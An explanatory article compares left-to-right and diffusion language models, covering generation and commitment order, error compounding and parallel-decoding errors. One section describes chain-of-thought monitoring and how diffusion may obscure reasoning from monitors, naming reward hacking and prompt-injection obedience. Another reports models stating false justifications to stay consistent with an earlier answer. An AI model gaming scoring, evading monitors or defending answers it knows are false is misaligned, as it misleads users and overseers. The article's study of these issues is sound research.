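# Whether generation order affects honesty, self-correction and monitorability in language models

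## How left-to-right and diffusion models write text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and it writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities. Most well-known models are autoregressive, meaning they generate tokens one at a time, from first to last. A smaller family, the diffusion language models, starts with blank or random text and turns it into readable prose over several rounds, working on many positions at once. Two models can therefore produce the same sentence but choose its words in different orders. The order affects how mistakes enter a text and whether the model can correct them, and it may affect how much a reader can learn from the reasoning a model writes alongside its answer.

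### One token at a time

Write a text x as the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. An autoregressive model computes its probability as a product, as Nie, Zhu and colleagues set out in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025):

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything to its left. To write, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Every step is the same task, so one network can learn them all, and training can run over all positions of a text in parallel. Dieleman, in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), attributes today's large language models to how well this method scales.

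By the chain rule of probability, the left-to-right formula can represent any distribution over texts exactly, and a right-to-left version would be just as valid. The restriction comes from sampling, because once the model has sampled x₃, it conditions every later token on x₃ and never returns to position 3. It can add words that retract a bad token, but that token stays in the text and in the input for everything the model writes next.

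This limitation matters most when the answer has to come first. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning second. Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, had to answer before writing any intermediate results, and it printed −1. It then worked through the arithmetic correctly, reached −25 and appended a correction.

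### Filling in blanks

Masked diffusion is the easiest kind of diffusion to picture. Nie and colleagues used it for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch. For each training text, they picked a random number t between 0 and 1, blanked out each token with probability t, and had the network predict the missing tokens from the context on both sides. The training loss counts only the blanks and is weighted by 1/t, so a text with few blanks counts about as much as one with many. Minimising this loss lowers an upper bound on the negative log-probability of real text, whereas autoregressive training minimises that quantity directly.

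LLaDA writes by running the process backwards. It starts with the prompt and a row of blanks, and predicts a token for every blank in one pass. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, turns the others back into blanks, and predicts again with the kept tokens as context. When it goes from noise level t to a lower level s, it turns a share s/t of the new predictions back into blanks. With eight blanks and four equal steps, it turns back six of eight predictions, then four of six, then two of four, then none, so each step adds two tokens to the text. In principle, the predictions to keep should be chosen at random, but *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training such models, reports that keeping those with the highest probability gives clearly better results.

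At each step, LLaDA can turn the tokens it has just predicted back into blanks, but never those it kept at an earlier step, as *MDPO* also points out. Nie and colleagues call this "remasking", which can be misread as revision. In plain masked diffusion, a filled position never reopens, and *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (2026) describes this as the standard procedure. *Time-Anchored Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls this rule "carry-over unmasking", which means that the model must reproduce the existing token at a filled position with probability 1. A plain masked model can therefore choose where to write next, but it can no more withdraw a token than an autoregressive model can. Later samplers do reopen positions, including the one in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), which gives each filled position some chance of becoming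 blank again.

Filling several positions in one pass can also produce inconsistent text, because the model draws each token independently of the others in that pass. If a sentence could end equally well in "New York" or "Los Angeles", two simultaneous draws can produce "New Angeles", and the plain version cannot correct it later. Filling fewer positions per pass reduces this risk but makes generation slower.

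The two families overlap. A masked model that always fills the leftmost blank is writing autoregressively, as Ni, Wang and colleagues note in *The Flexibility Trap* (2026). Many diffusion models also divide a long output into blocks and finish each block before starting the next, so smaller blocks give the model less freedom to choose the order in which it writes. Blocks of one token give it none. Ni and colleagues ran most of their experiments with blocks of 32 tokens.

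### Starting from random words

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released with open weights in 2026, starts from uniform noise instead of blanks, so every position initially holds a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) call it a masked model in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, but the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* specifies uniform noise in both training and sampling, and Dieleman also classes it as a uniform-noise model. This difference affects correction because a random token, unlike a blank, isn't marked as needing replacement. The network therefore has to learn to treat every position as possibly wrong, including those that already hold a plausible word.

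The model works on a canvas of 256 positions. It first reads the prompt from left to right, as an autoregressive model would, and then makes repeated passes over the canvas in which every position can use information from every other. Each pass, or denoising step, produces a probability distribution for each position, and the sampler draws a candidate token from each distribution. The sampler then ranks the positions by entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and is zero when one token has all the probability. Starting with the lowest-entropy position, it accepts candidates as long as the entropies of those already accepted total no more than 0.1. It fills every other position with a new random token. The next pass starts from this canvas and the self-conditioning vectors, a numerical summary of the last predictions.

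The budget of 0.1 is strict. If the model gave 99 to 1 odds between two tokens at every position, each position would have an entropy of about 0.056, and the sampler would accept only two of them. It can accept many positions at once if their entropy is near zero. The limit is there to avoid the "New Angeles" problem, since tokens the model is nearly certain about are unlikely to contradict one another. The sampler also sharpens the distributions as it runs. It stops when the average entropy is 0.005 or less and the top prediction at every position has stayed the same for two passes in a row, or after 48 passes if that doesn't happen. On average, it takes about 12 passes. The finished text consists of the top predictions from the last pass.

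A token is accepted for only one pass. On the next pass, the sampler tests all 256 positions again and can replace a previously accepted token with a different one or with noise. Asaria and colleagues logged the sampler's choices over 600 generations and found that positions lost their accepted status 4,524 times, with a mean of 7.5 times per generation and a median of 2. In 220 generations, this never happened. The sampler does reopen positions, but infrequently for a canvas of 256.

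On the arithmetic prompt that Gemma 4 got wrong, DiffusionGemma also began by giving −1 a high probability. One pass later its leading answer was −15, and it then changed to the correct answer, −25. The whole reply took five steps. The final text opens with −25 and doesn't include the earlier answers. The developers chose this example to demonstrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often the mechanism succeeds.

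The table below shows an invented example of each method being used to write a reply to "What is three plus four?" Each word counts as one token, and squares stand for blanks.

| After step | Left to right | Masked diffusion | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (empty) | □ □ □ □ □ | lamp under Tuesday green of |
| 1 | Seven | □ is □ plus □ | Six is copper plus violin |
| 2 | Seven is | □ is three plus four | harbour is three plus four |
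| 3 | Seven is three | Seven is three plus four | Seven is three plus four |
| 4 | Seven is three plus | (finished) | (no change, so it stops) |
| 5 | Seven is three plus four | | |

The left-to-right model had to produce "Seven" before any of the words that support it. The masked model generated "Seven" last, although it comes first in the text. In the third run, the sampler accepted "Six" at step 1 and discarded it at step 2, when the position had become uncertain. If the masked model had filled in "Six" at step 1, it could not have changed it later.

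DiffusionGemma can write tokens in any order only within a canvas of 256 positions. When a canvas is finished, the model reads it back in as context, freezes it permanently and starts the next one. A long reply is therefore autoregressive from canvas to canvas, which limits the comparison with left-to-right models. In its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before replying, DiffusionGemma averaged about 4,000 tokens per reply across seven benchmarks, or about sixteen canvases, so most of the reasoning is already frozen when it reaches the final answer. On grade-school mathematics problems without thinking, it averaged 298 tokens, little more than one canvas, so the answer and its reasoning can mostly take shape together.

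### Why people read a model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes on the way to its answer. An autoregressive model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its network, but it can write down intermediate results for later passes to build on. This is why working through a problem in words helps it with hard questions. It also helps people supervise the model, because a long series of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens, which they can read.

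*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) gives several reasons to monitor a model's chain of thought. Some kinds of misbehaviour often show up only there, such as reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it, and obedience to prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted in material the model reads. Automated monitors with access to the chain of thought do much better than those without it. A developer can have a second model check the text for signs of misuse or of goals that conflict with the developer's, and several proposals for showing that a powerful system is safe to deploy rely heavily on such monitoring. These uses all assume that the text is closely related to the computation behind the answer, which researchers had reason to doubt well before diffusion models appeared.

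Diffusion raises further doubts about whether the final text shows how the model produced it. Engels and colleagues point out that, within a canvas, later words can influence earlier ones, and that the model can drop a word it had favoured without leaving a trace in the final text. The model may never have worked in the top-to-bottom order in which people read the result. However, the drafts between passes can be saved, and an autoregressive model has no equivalent of them.

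### The models in late 2026

Engels and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most frontier systems were autoregressive models that reasoned through a chain of thought, and in August Dieleman described modern language models as autoregressive "by and large". However, diffusion models are no longer confined to research.

DiffusionGemma is the most convenient of these models for research. Google DeepMind made it by retraining a Gemma 4 model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token, so researchers can compare it with an autoregressive counterpart. The comparison is imperfect because the retraining changed more than the order of writing. It also made DiffusionGemma much faster, somewhat less accurate and briefer in its reasoning. DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right, so researchers can also compare the two orders using the same weights.

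*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes successors to LLaDA with 16 and 100 billion parameters. These models fill in blanks block by block, but they can also replace a token already in place when another becomes probable enough. In one setting, they can go back to earlier blocks as well. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) presents NVIDIA models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on both next-token prediction and block-wise diffusion. The operator can choose to have them write from left to right, write by diffusion, or draft by diffusion and then check the draft from left to right.

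The main commercial line of diffusion language models is Inception's Mercury. *Introducing Mercury 2*, by Inception's chief executive, Ermon, describes a reasoning model that refines many tokens in parallel over a few steps. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* called the next version the largest diffusion language model ever trained, to the company's knowledge, and Constantin's *Inception's Mercury 3* (2026) reported the release of Mercury 3 in October. Inception keeps Mercury's weights private, so outside researchers studying what happens between denoising steps have to use the open models.

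These systems raise three questions. The first is whether a model that can fix words in place out of order, or revise them later, leaves fewer errors in its finished text. The second is whether it is more honest, meaning that it states what it internally represents as true. A model can fail to do this even when it has the right answer. The third is whether people can still tell, from the text or its intermediate drafts, how the model reached the final text.

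## Printed order, commitment order and reasoning order

A model may settle on the words of a reply in a different order from the one in which they appear on the page. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes output order from generation order, and both from the order of the reasoning inside the model.

Printed order is the order of positions in the finished text. Commitment order is the order in which tokens become final. If cᵢ is the step after which the token at position i never changes, then position i commits before position j when cᵢ < cⱼ. An autoregressive model writes token i at step i and can't change it later, so cᵢ = i and the two orders are identical. Reasoning order is the order in which the network's internal computation settles the intermediate results and the answer. A log of tokens doesn't contain this order, so researchers have to infer it, for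 example by training a small classifier (a probe) to predict the answer from the network's internal activations.

### Four cases

| Case | Printed order | Commitment order | Reasoning order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model that reasons, then answers | Reasoning, answer | Reasoning, answer | Reasoning, answer (if the text is faithful) |
| Autoregressive model told to answer first | Answer, reasoning | Answer, reasoning | Answer before the printed reasoning |
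| Autoregressive model whose activations reveal the answer at the start | Reasoning, answer | Reasoning, answer | Answer first, at least provisionally |
| Diffusion model that fixes its last line first | Reasoning, answer | Answer, reasoning | Unknown from the tokens |

A model told to answer first, like Gemma 4 in the earlier example, can still do some arithmetic inside the network before its first token. The first and third cases look identical from the text alone. A probe can distinguish them, although later reasoning could still overturn an answer that the probe reads early.

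The fourth case is common in some models. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, ran LLaDA-8B on competition mathematics problems with 512 positions and 512 denoising steps. The answer typically committed 23% of the way through, and the median reasoning token 50% of the way through. In 74% of responses, the answer committed before the median token of the reasoning that precedes it in the text. An answer that commits this early isn't necessarily a blind guess, because the network had already made over a hundred passes, each with the whole question as input. The log of tokens doesn't show what was computed in those passes.

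A model can also print its answer first but settle it late. Yu and colleagues gave LLaDA arithmetic problems of graded difficulty and told it to print the answer first. For simple additions, the whole answer was in place after about 10 of 256 steps. For nested formulas, it took about 203 steps, by which time much of the text printed below the answer was already there. When they forced the same model to write from left to right, the answer was in place within 10 to 13 steps at every level. They attribute the delay to the model giving hard answers low probability, because the sampler leaves such tokens until later. They describe this as reasoning before answering, but they infer the reasoning from when tokens settled.

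### First acceptance and final commitment

In plain masked diffusion, a token commits at the step when the sampler accepts it. Shen, Ku and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Block Ahead* that in DiffusionGemma, no position is final until the whole canvas is. In the uniform-noise run in the earlier table, the sampler first accepted a token for the opening position, "Six", at step 1, but the position committed only at step 3, to "Seven". Nothing at step 3 marks "Seven" as final, so an observer can identify the commitment step only after the run ends.

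Researchers have defined commitment in several ways. Asaria and colleagues logged when a token was first accepted at each position. *Sumi* (2026), which describes a 7-billion-parameter uniform-noise model, uses the first step at which a position holds its final token, even if that token later leaves and returns. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) is stricter and requires the model's top prediction to match the final token at every later step, with a probability of at least 0.9. The same run can therefore have different commitment orders under different definitions.

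For DiffusionGemma the choice seems to matter little. In *Blurring the Block Boundaries*, Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026) compared the first accepted token with the final one at 237,496 positions in answers to programming problems. The two differed at only 633 positions (0.27%). This result is compatible with the thousands of reversals that Asaria and colleagues counted, because a position can lose its token, hold noise for a pass and then get the same token back.

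Neither first acceptance nor commitment follows the order in which training hides tokens, because training picks those tokens at random. Hou and Kwok (2026), in *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models*, calculated how often a masked model would by chance see the pattern that left-to-right writing produces, with everything before a position visible and everything from it onwards blank. If the masking rate is uniform between 0 and 1, every number of blanks from 0 to L is equally likely, and so is every arrangement of a given number. The probability of seeing exactly the first k tokens and no others is therefore

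1 / ((L + 1) · C(L, k)),

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of L. For a five-token text with two tokens visible, it is 1/(6 × 10), or 1 in 60. Halfway through a text of 1,024 tokens, it is about 10⁻³¹⁰. A model trained on whole texts of that length practically never practises writing the middle from left to right, yet may still do so when it generates.

### Measuring the order

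Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, turns a commitment order into one number. As Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, define it, a pair of tokens is concordant if the one further left committed first and discordant if it committed second. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n tokens,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

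The denominator is the number of pairs. Strict left-to-right writing gives 1, strict right-to-left writing gives −1, and a value near 0 means that position and time of writing are barely correlated.

Take the masked-diffusion version of "Seven is three plus four" from the earlier table. The sampler filled "is" and "plus" at step 1, "three" and "four" at step 2, and "Seven" at step 3. In printed order, the commitment steps are 3, 1, 2, 1, 2, and five tokens make ten pairs:

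- "Seven" stands to the left of four words that all committed before it, which gives four discordant pairs.
- "is" committed before "three" and "four", which gives two concordant pairs, and tied with "plus".
- "three" committed after "plus", which gives one discordant pair, and tied with "four".
- "plus" committed before "four", which gives one concordant pair.

So C = 3, D = 5, and τ = −2/10 = −0.2. A variant called τ_b allows for ties. Only eight of the ten pairs have different commitment steps, so the denominator of τ_b is √(10 × 8) instead of 10, which gives −0.22.

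The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of ties. If the model had written the first three words in one step and the last two in the next, no pair would be out of order, but τ_b would be 6/√(10 × 6), or 0.77. In general, a text with no discordant pairs scores √(1 − f), where f is the share of tied pairs. A model that writes many tokens at once therefore can't reach 1, even if it writes no pair out of order.

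### The order in which DiffusionGemma writes

Asaria and colleagues assembled 686 prompts covering six kinds of task and recorded which positions DiffusionGemma's sampler accepted on each call. Their main results come from 20 prompts of each kind, each run with five different random seeds. The ceilings in this table are calculated from the formula above and are approximate because they use the average share of ties.

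| Task | Prompts assembled | τ_b (95% interval) | Tied pairs | Ceiling from ties | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 200 | 0.51 (0.46 to 0.57) | 28% | 0.85 | 25.5 |
| Code completion | 164 | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.53) | 49% | 0.71 | 23.0 |
| Code from a description | 200 | 0.60 (0.56 to 0.65) | 19% | 0.90 | 19.8 |
| Factual recall | 52 | 0.46 (0.42 to 0.50) | 50% | 0.71 | 5.8 |
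| Open-ended prose | 40 | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54) | 11% | 0.94 | 12.6 |
| JSON (structured data) | 30 | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.00) | 72% | 0.53 | 8.5 |

DiffusionGemma leaned towards left-to-right order in five of the six tasks. The exception was JSON, where nearly three quarters of token pairs arrived in the same call and the rest split about evenly between the two directions. Across all six tasks, between 9% and 21% of pairs became visible in the reverse of printed order.

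Asaria and colleagues computed the score of a hypothetical model that finishes one group of 16 tokens before starting the next. It scored 0.94 to 0.96 on mathematics, code and prose, well above DiffusionGemma. They attribute most of the gap to ties, but based on their figures, reversals seem to matter more. In mathematics, ties alone would lower the score to about 0.85, and DiffusionGemma scored 0.51. On factual recall the hypothetical model scored only 0.41, below DiffusionGemma, because many answers fit into one or two groups.

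The paper also warns that padding can distort the correlation. A short reply leaves much of the canvas to end-of-text markers, which the model predicts with high confidence almost immediately. It commits to these markers first, although they are at the far right, so counting them gives a correlation of about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards. The figures in the table exclude them. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that LLaDA2-flash, a masked model with 100 billion parameters, tended to place the end marker first in its last block and then fill in the text before it, although τ was above 0.8 on mathematics, reasoning and code.

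Grouping tokens before measuring their order can also mislead. On mathematics, the correlation was 0.59 between groups of 4 tokens and 0.91 between groups of 64, because more of the disorder falls inside larger groups, where it isn't measured. After an earlier run with two seeds, Asaria and colleagues thought the model wrote in blocks of 16, but they withdrew that interpretation after the larger run.

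Mann and colleagues found a stronger tendency in the same model. The median τ_b per canvas was 0.76 on programming problems and 0.84 on graduate-level science questions, and τ_b was positive in 99% of canvases. The programming median is higher than the maximum τ_b that ties allow for the code completions in the table, so the replies they measured probably had fewer ties, as longer replies would.

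Both studies describe order within a canvas. In a reply of sixteen canvases, about 94% of token pairs span two canvases and so commit from left to right. Long replies are therefore much closer to autoregressive order than the correlations suggest.

Asaria and colleagues note that a high correlation wouldn't show that the model reasons from left to right. A position that holds noise can still pass on a prediction through the self-conditioning vectors, which Engels and colleagues describe as weighted towards the likelier tokens. An answer may therefore influence the rest of the canvas before the sampler accepts it.

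### Why diffusion models drift towards left-to-right order

DiffusionGemma's sampler ranks positions by certainty and uses position only to break ties, so the left-to-right drift needs another explanation. One likely cause is that tokens are easiest to predict next to text already in place, and at the start the only such text is the prompt, which is on the left.

Generation order depends on how the sampler uses certainty. Sumi's developers trained it from scratch with an objective that favours no order. When its sampler chose the positions where it could make the most confident improvement, an order emerged, which Mann and colleagues read as left-to-right on three of four tasks. Under ancestral sampling, which follows the diffusion process without favouring confident positions, the order had almost no structure. The test used only 30 questions per task.

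Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, attribute much of the difficulty to training data. They had an autoregressive model score each segment of a text twice, once given the prompt and all earlier segments and once given the prompt alone. On average, the earlier segments greatly increased a segment's log-probability, both in ordinary web pages and in long worked solutions in mathematics, and in the solutions the gain grew as the argument went on. This dependence is a good reason not to write the segments simultaneously, but it doesn't explain a first-to-last order, because by Bayes' rule the earlier segments gain exactly as much log-probability from the later one as it gains from them.

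Their fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to the question of direction. They measured how often a model fills the leftmost remaining blank when it chooses positions by confidence. For LLaDA, the share of such steps rose from 0.73 to 0.81 after further training on long worked solutions. For Dream, another masked model, it rose from 0.92 to 0.93, with little room to go higher. LLaDA's figures are partly a result of Li and colleagues making it write block by block to keep its output usable. A decoder designed for speed also raised the shares without any retraining, to 0.87 for LLaDA and 0.94 for Dream. Choosing positions at random removed the drift toward left-to-right order, but accuracy on mathematics collapsed.

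As a remedy, they trained both models on about 103,000 examples, each with several independent solutions side by side, followed by a summary. The models then wrote all the solutions at once, but the decoder required them to add tokens to every solution at each step. The result therefore doesn't show that the new data changed the order the models would have chosen themselves.

A model's starting point probably contributes too. Dream, unlike LLaDA, began as an autoregressive model. Hou and Kwok point to another adapted model, Fast-dLLM v2, which received about 1 billion tokens of diffusion training after 18 trillion tokens of left-to-right training. Converting Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma used less than 10% of the original token budget, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*.

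Training in blocks also pushes the model toward left-to-right order, because it sees all the text before the current block and none of the text after. For a given token, Hou and Kwok measured the share of other positions that match left-to-right writing, meaning that those on the left are visible and those on the right are hidden. With random masking over a whole text, the expected share is 50%. With blocks of 32 tokens, it is 50% in the first block, 75% in the second and 95% in the tenth.

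The drift is weaker in some kinds of diffusion model than in others. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* reports less drift within blocks for a 3-billion-parameter model that refines continuous vectors instead of discrete tokens than for a masked model that fills in its most confident predictions first.

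## How early errors become fixed

Some critics of autoregressive models argue that errors must accumulate as a text gets longer, because the model can't withdraw a token, later text depends on earlier tokens, and one error makes others more likely. The first two premises follow from how these models generate text. The third is an empirical claim, and the best-known version of the argument doesn't use it.

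### The compounding formula

That version comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, took e to be the probability that any one token moves the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that a text of n tokens is still correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong (e = 0.01), a text of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". When he repeated the argument in September 2025, he added on his slide that it assumes independent errors, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

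The algebra is correct, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. None of these requires left-to-right order, so the formula also applies to a plain masked diffusion model that fills one blank at a time and can't change it afterward.

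The same formula can also support optimism, because small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve it for the number of steps at which success falls to one half, ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate per step. The result is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%.

### Allowing for repair

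Miranda proposes testing the formula against a model with two states, in which a text is either on track or in error. Suppose that at each step a text on track goes wrong with probability e, and a text in error returns to the right track with probability r. If xₜ is the probability of being in error after step t, then

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)xₜ + e(1 − xₜ).

In the long run x stops changing, and setting the two sides equal gives x = e/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the text is in error about 9% of the time. If the text starts out correct, x reaches 8% after 20 steps and then levels off.

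The 9% is the chance that an error is outstanding at a given moment, whereas LeCun's (1 − e)ⁿ is the chance that no error has ever occurred, which repairs don't change. Outstanding errors matter for a mathematics problem in which only the final answer counts, but LeCun's figure is more appropriate for a program that has to run exactly as printed, because an autoregressive model can only repair an error by adding more text.

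The result also depends heavily on r. With r = 0.001, the text would spend 91% of its time in error.

### What both models leave out

Both models treat all tokens alike. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, decide whether a long text holds together. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. With k key tokens, their formula is

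P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of key tokens and of all others.

Concentrating the errors in a few tokens doesn't help by itself. If the average error rate stayed at 1% and every error fell on the key 9%, each key token would go wrong 11% of the time. A text of 1,000 tokens would then be correct about once in 40,000 attempts, slightly worse than before. Arbuzov and colleagues predict a gentler decline because they also hypothesize that k grows more slowly than the text. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

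Length may be the wrong variable for explaining why accuracy falls. LeCun's slide refers to a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues, whose tasks included multi-digit multiplication. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that accuracy there falls with the number of dependent calculations, which isn't the same as the number of tokens. It finds a similar mismatch in four other papers often cited as evidence that accuracy declines with length. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) does derive an exponential decline in correct reasoning, but largely by assuming that the chance of a correct step shrinks exponentially.

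The models also leave out the third premise, that earlier errors make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) adds it with a simple approximation. If q is the error rate after a correct history and c is the effect of earlier errors, the error rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. If q and c were both 0.01, the rate would rise from 1% at the first step to 2.7% at the hundredth. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't estimate c from data.

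Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of common words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on.

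To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented histories containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but they also did worse after one with errors. The researchers call this effect "self-conditioning", which is different from DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors.

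Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can therefore lower the predicted accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that in repetitive tasks, errors accumulate faster than independent errors would, and accuracy typically collapses between 10 and 300 items.

### The snowballing experiment of 2023

The classic demonstration of one error leading to another is by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that a model would struggle to answer in a single pass:

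- whether a number is prime (it always was)
- whether a US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
- whether a list of 12 flights connects two cities (it never did)

ChatGPT began 98.40% of its replies with "Yes" or "No" before explaining, and GPT-4 did so in 95.67% of its replies. ChatGPT got 39.87% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 16.6%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For instance, GPT-4 said 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677.

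Zhang, Press and colleagues then extracted the false claims and asked the same model about each one in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67.37% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87.03%. The researchers concluded that the models had made these claims to stay consistent with an answer already given, not because they lacked knowledge. Every claim in this second stage was false, so a general tendency to reject claims would have raised both figures.

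Changing the order removed most of the errors. When the prompt asked the models to think step by step, they answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. This improvement combines the effects of order and extra computation, because the models could now write down intermediate results before answering. Step-by-step prompting didn't stop errors from spreading. Among GPT-4's remaining wrong replies, 94.90% contained a false claim that the model could separately identify as false. Zhang, Press and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of the error and a correct solution.

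### What changed with reasoning models

Later models are trained to reason at length before answering, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models in thinking mode were not affected by errors in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be due to the training, or it may be because the models' input doesn't include their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each new turn more or less from scratch. Removing earlier turns from the input also helped models that answered without thinking, which supports the second explanation.

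Reasoning also lengthened the tasks that models could complete in one turn. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could reliably add up no more than six numbers, while GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176 at 80% accuracy. Under the no-repair formula, that result would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per number. The score alone doesn't show whether GPT-5 made so few errors or made more and repaired some of them.

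Recovery within a single chain of thought is less complete. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen et al., 2025) took correct solutions to competition problems, removed the explicit statements of the answer, and gave them to a model as its own first reasoning step. A second version changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the reasoning. With the altered version, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B, so the models still recovered in a substantial minority of cases. The comparison is harsh because the correct version gave them a nearly finished solution. On the paper's own benchmark of faulty first steps, the largest drop among eight models was 11.4%.

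*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers from four models and classed 89% of them as cases in which the model made an early mistake and never escaped it. The share was 93% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest, GPT-OSS-120B. The sample contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often models make an early mistake and then recover.

### Tokens that can't see each other

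Mixed names such as "New Angeles" are an error that left-to-right writing rules out. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, a model that draws both tokens in the same pass makes two independent even choices, one between "New" and "Los" and one between "York" and "Angeles":

| Result | Correct probability | One token at a time | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 50% | 25% |
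| Los Angeles | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Los York | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Half the results are mixed names, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right at each position. A model that wrote "New" first would give "York" a probability of 1 in the next pass.

Better training can't remove this error. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits the error of one parallel step into two parts, and Zhong and colleagues give the same decomposition:

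error = Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ) + KL(q ‖ ∏ᵢ qᵢ).

KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Here q is the true joint distribution of the tokens, qᵢ is the true distribution at position i, and pᵢ is the model's. The sum shrinks as the model improves. The last term depends only on how closely the tokens are linked in real text, and in the example it is exactly 1 bit.

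*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) uses simple list operations to test models that fill several positions at once. Reversing a list has only one correct result, so a model can fill the positions independently. Shuffling a list accepts any order, but each item must appear exactly once, so every choice limits the others. An ideal model that fills two positions at a time shuffles four items correctly with probability 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%, and the probability approaches zero as the list grows.

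The experiments matched the theory. After fine-tuning, LLaDA 1.5 shuffled lists almost perfectly when it filled one token at a time, but did worse when it filled several positions at once. The 2025 version of Inception's Mercury was nearly perfect at reversing lists of up to 20 items but failed increasingly at shuffling them, although shuffling is easier for people and for the autoregressive models tested.

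DiffusionGemma's entropy budget handles the city example well. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so accepting either half of the name uses up the budget of 0.1 and leaves the other half for a later pass.

### Committing too early

In plain masked diffusion, a wrong token also limits the text on both sides of it, because the model conditions on that token when it fills the remaining blanks. In an autoregressive model, an error can affect only the text that comes after it. If a masked diffusion model has already filled in a wrong answer, it may then write the reasoning above that answer to fit it.

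*SetCommit* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a model fills in a sentence about plants that received no water for several weeks. At first, the model gives "grew" a probability of 0.71 after "The plants", and a sampler that picks the tokens the model is most confident in commits it immediately. If the sampler instead commits "no" first and leaves the verb blank, the model gives "died" a probability of 0.99 on the next pass.

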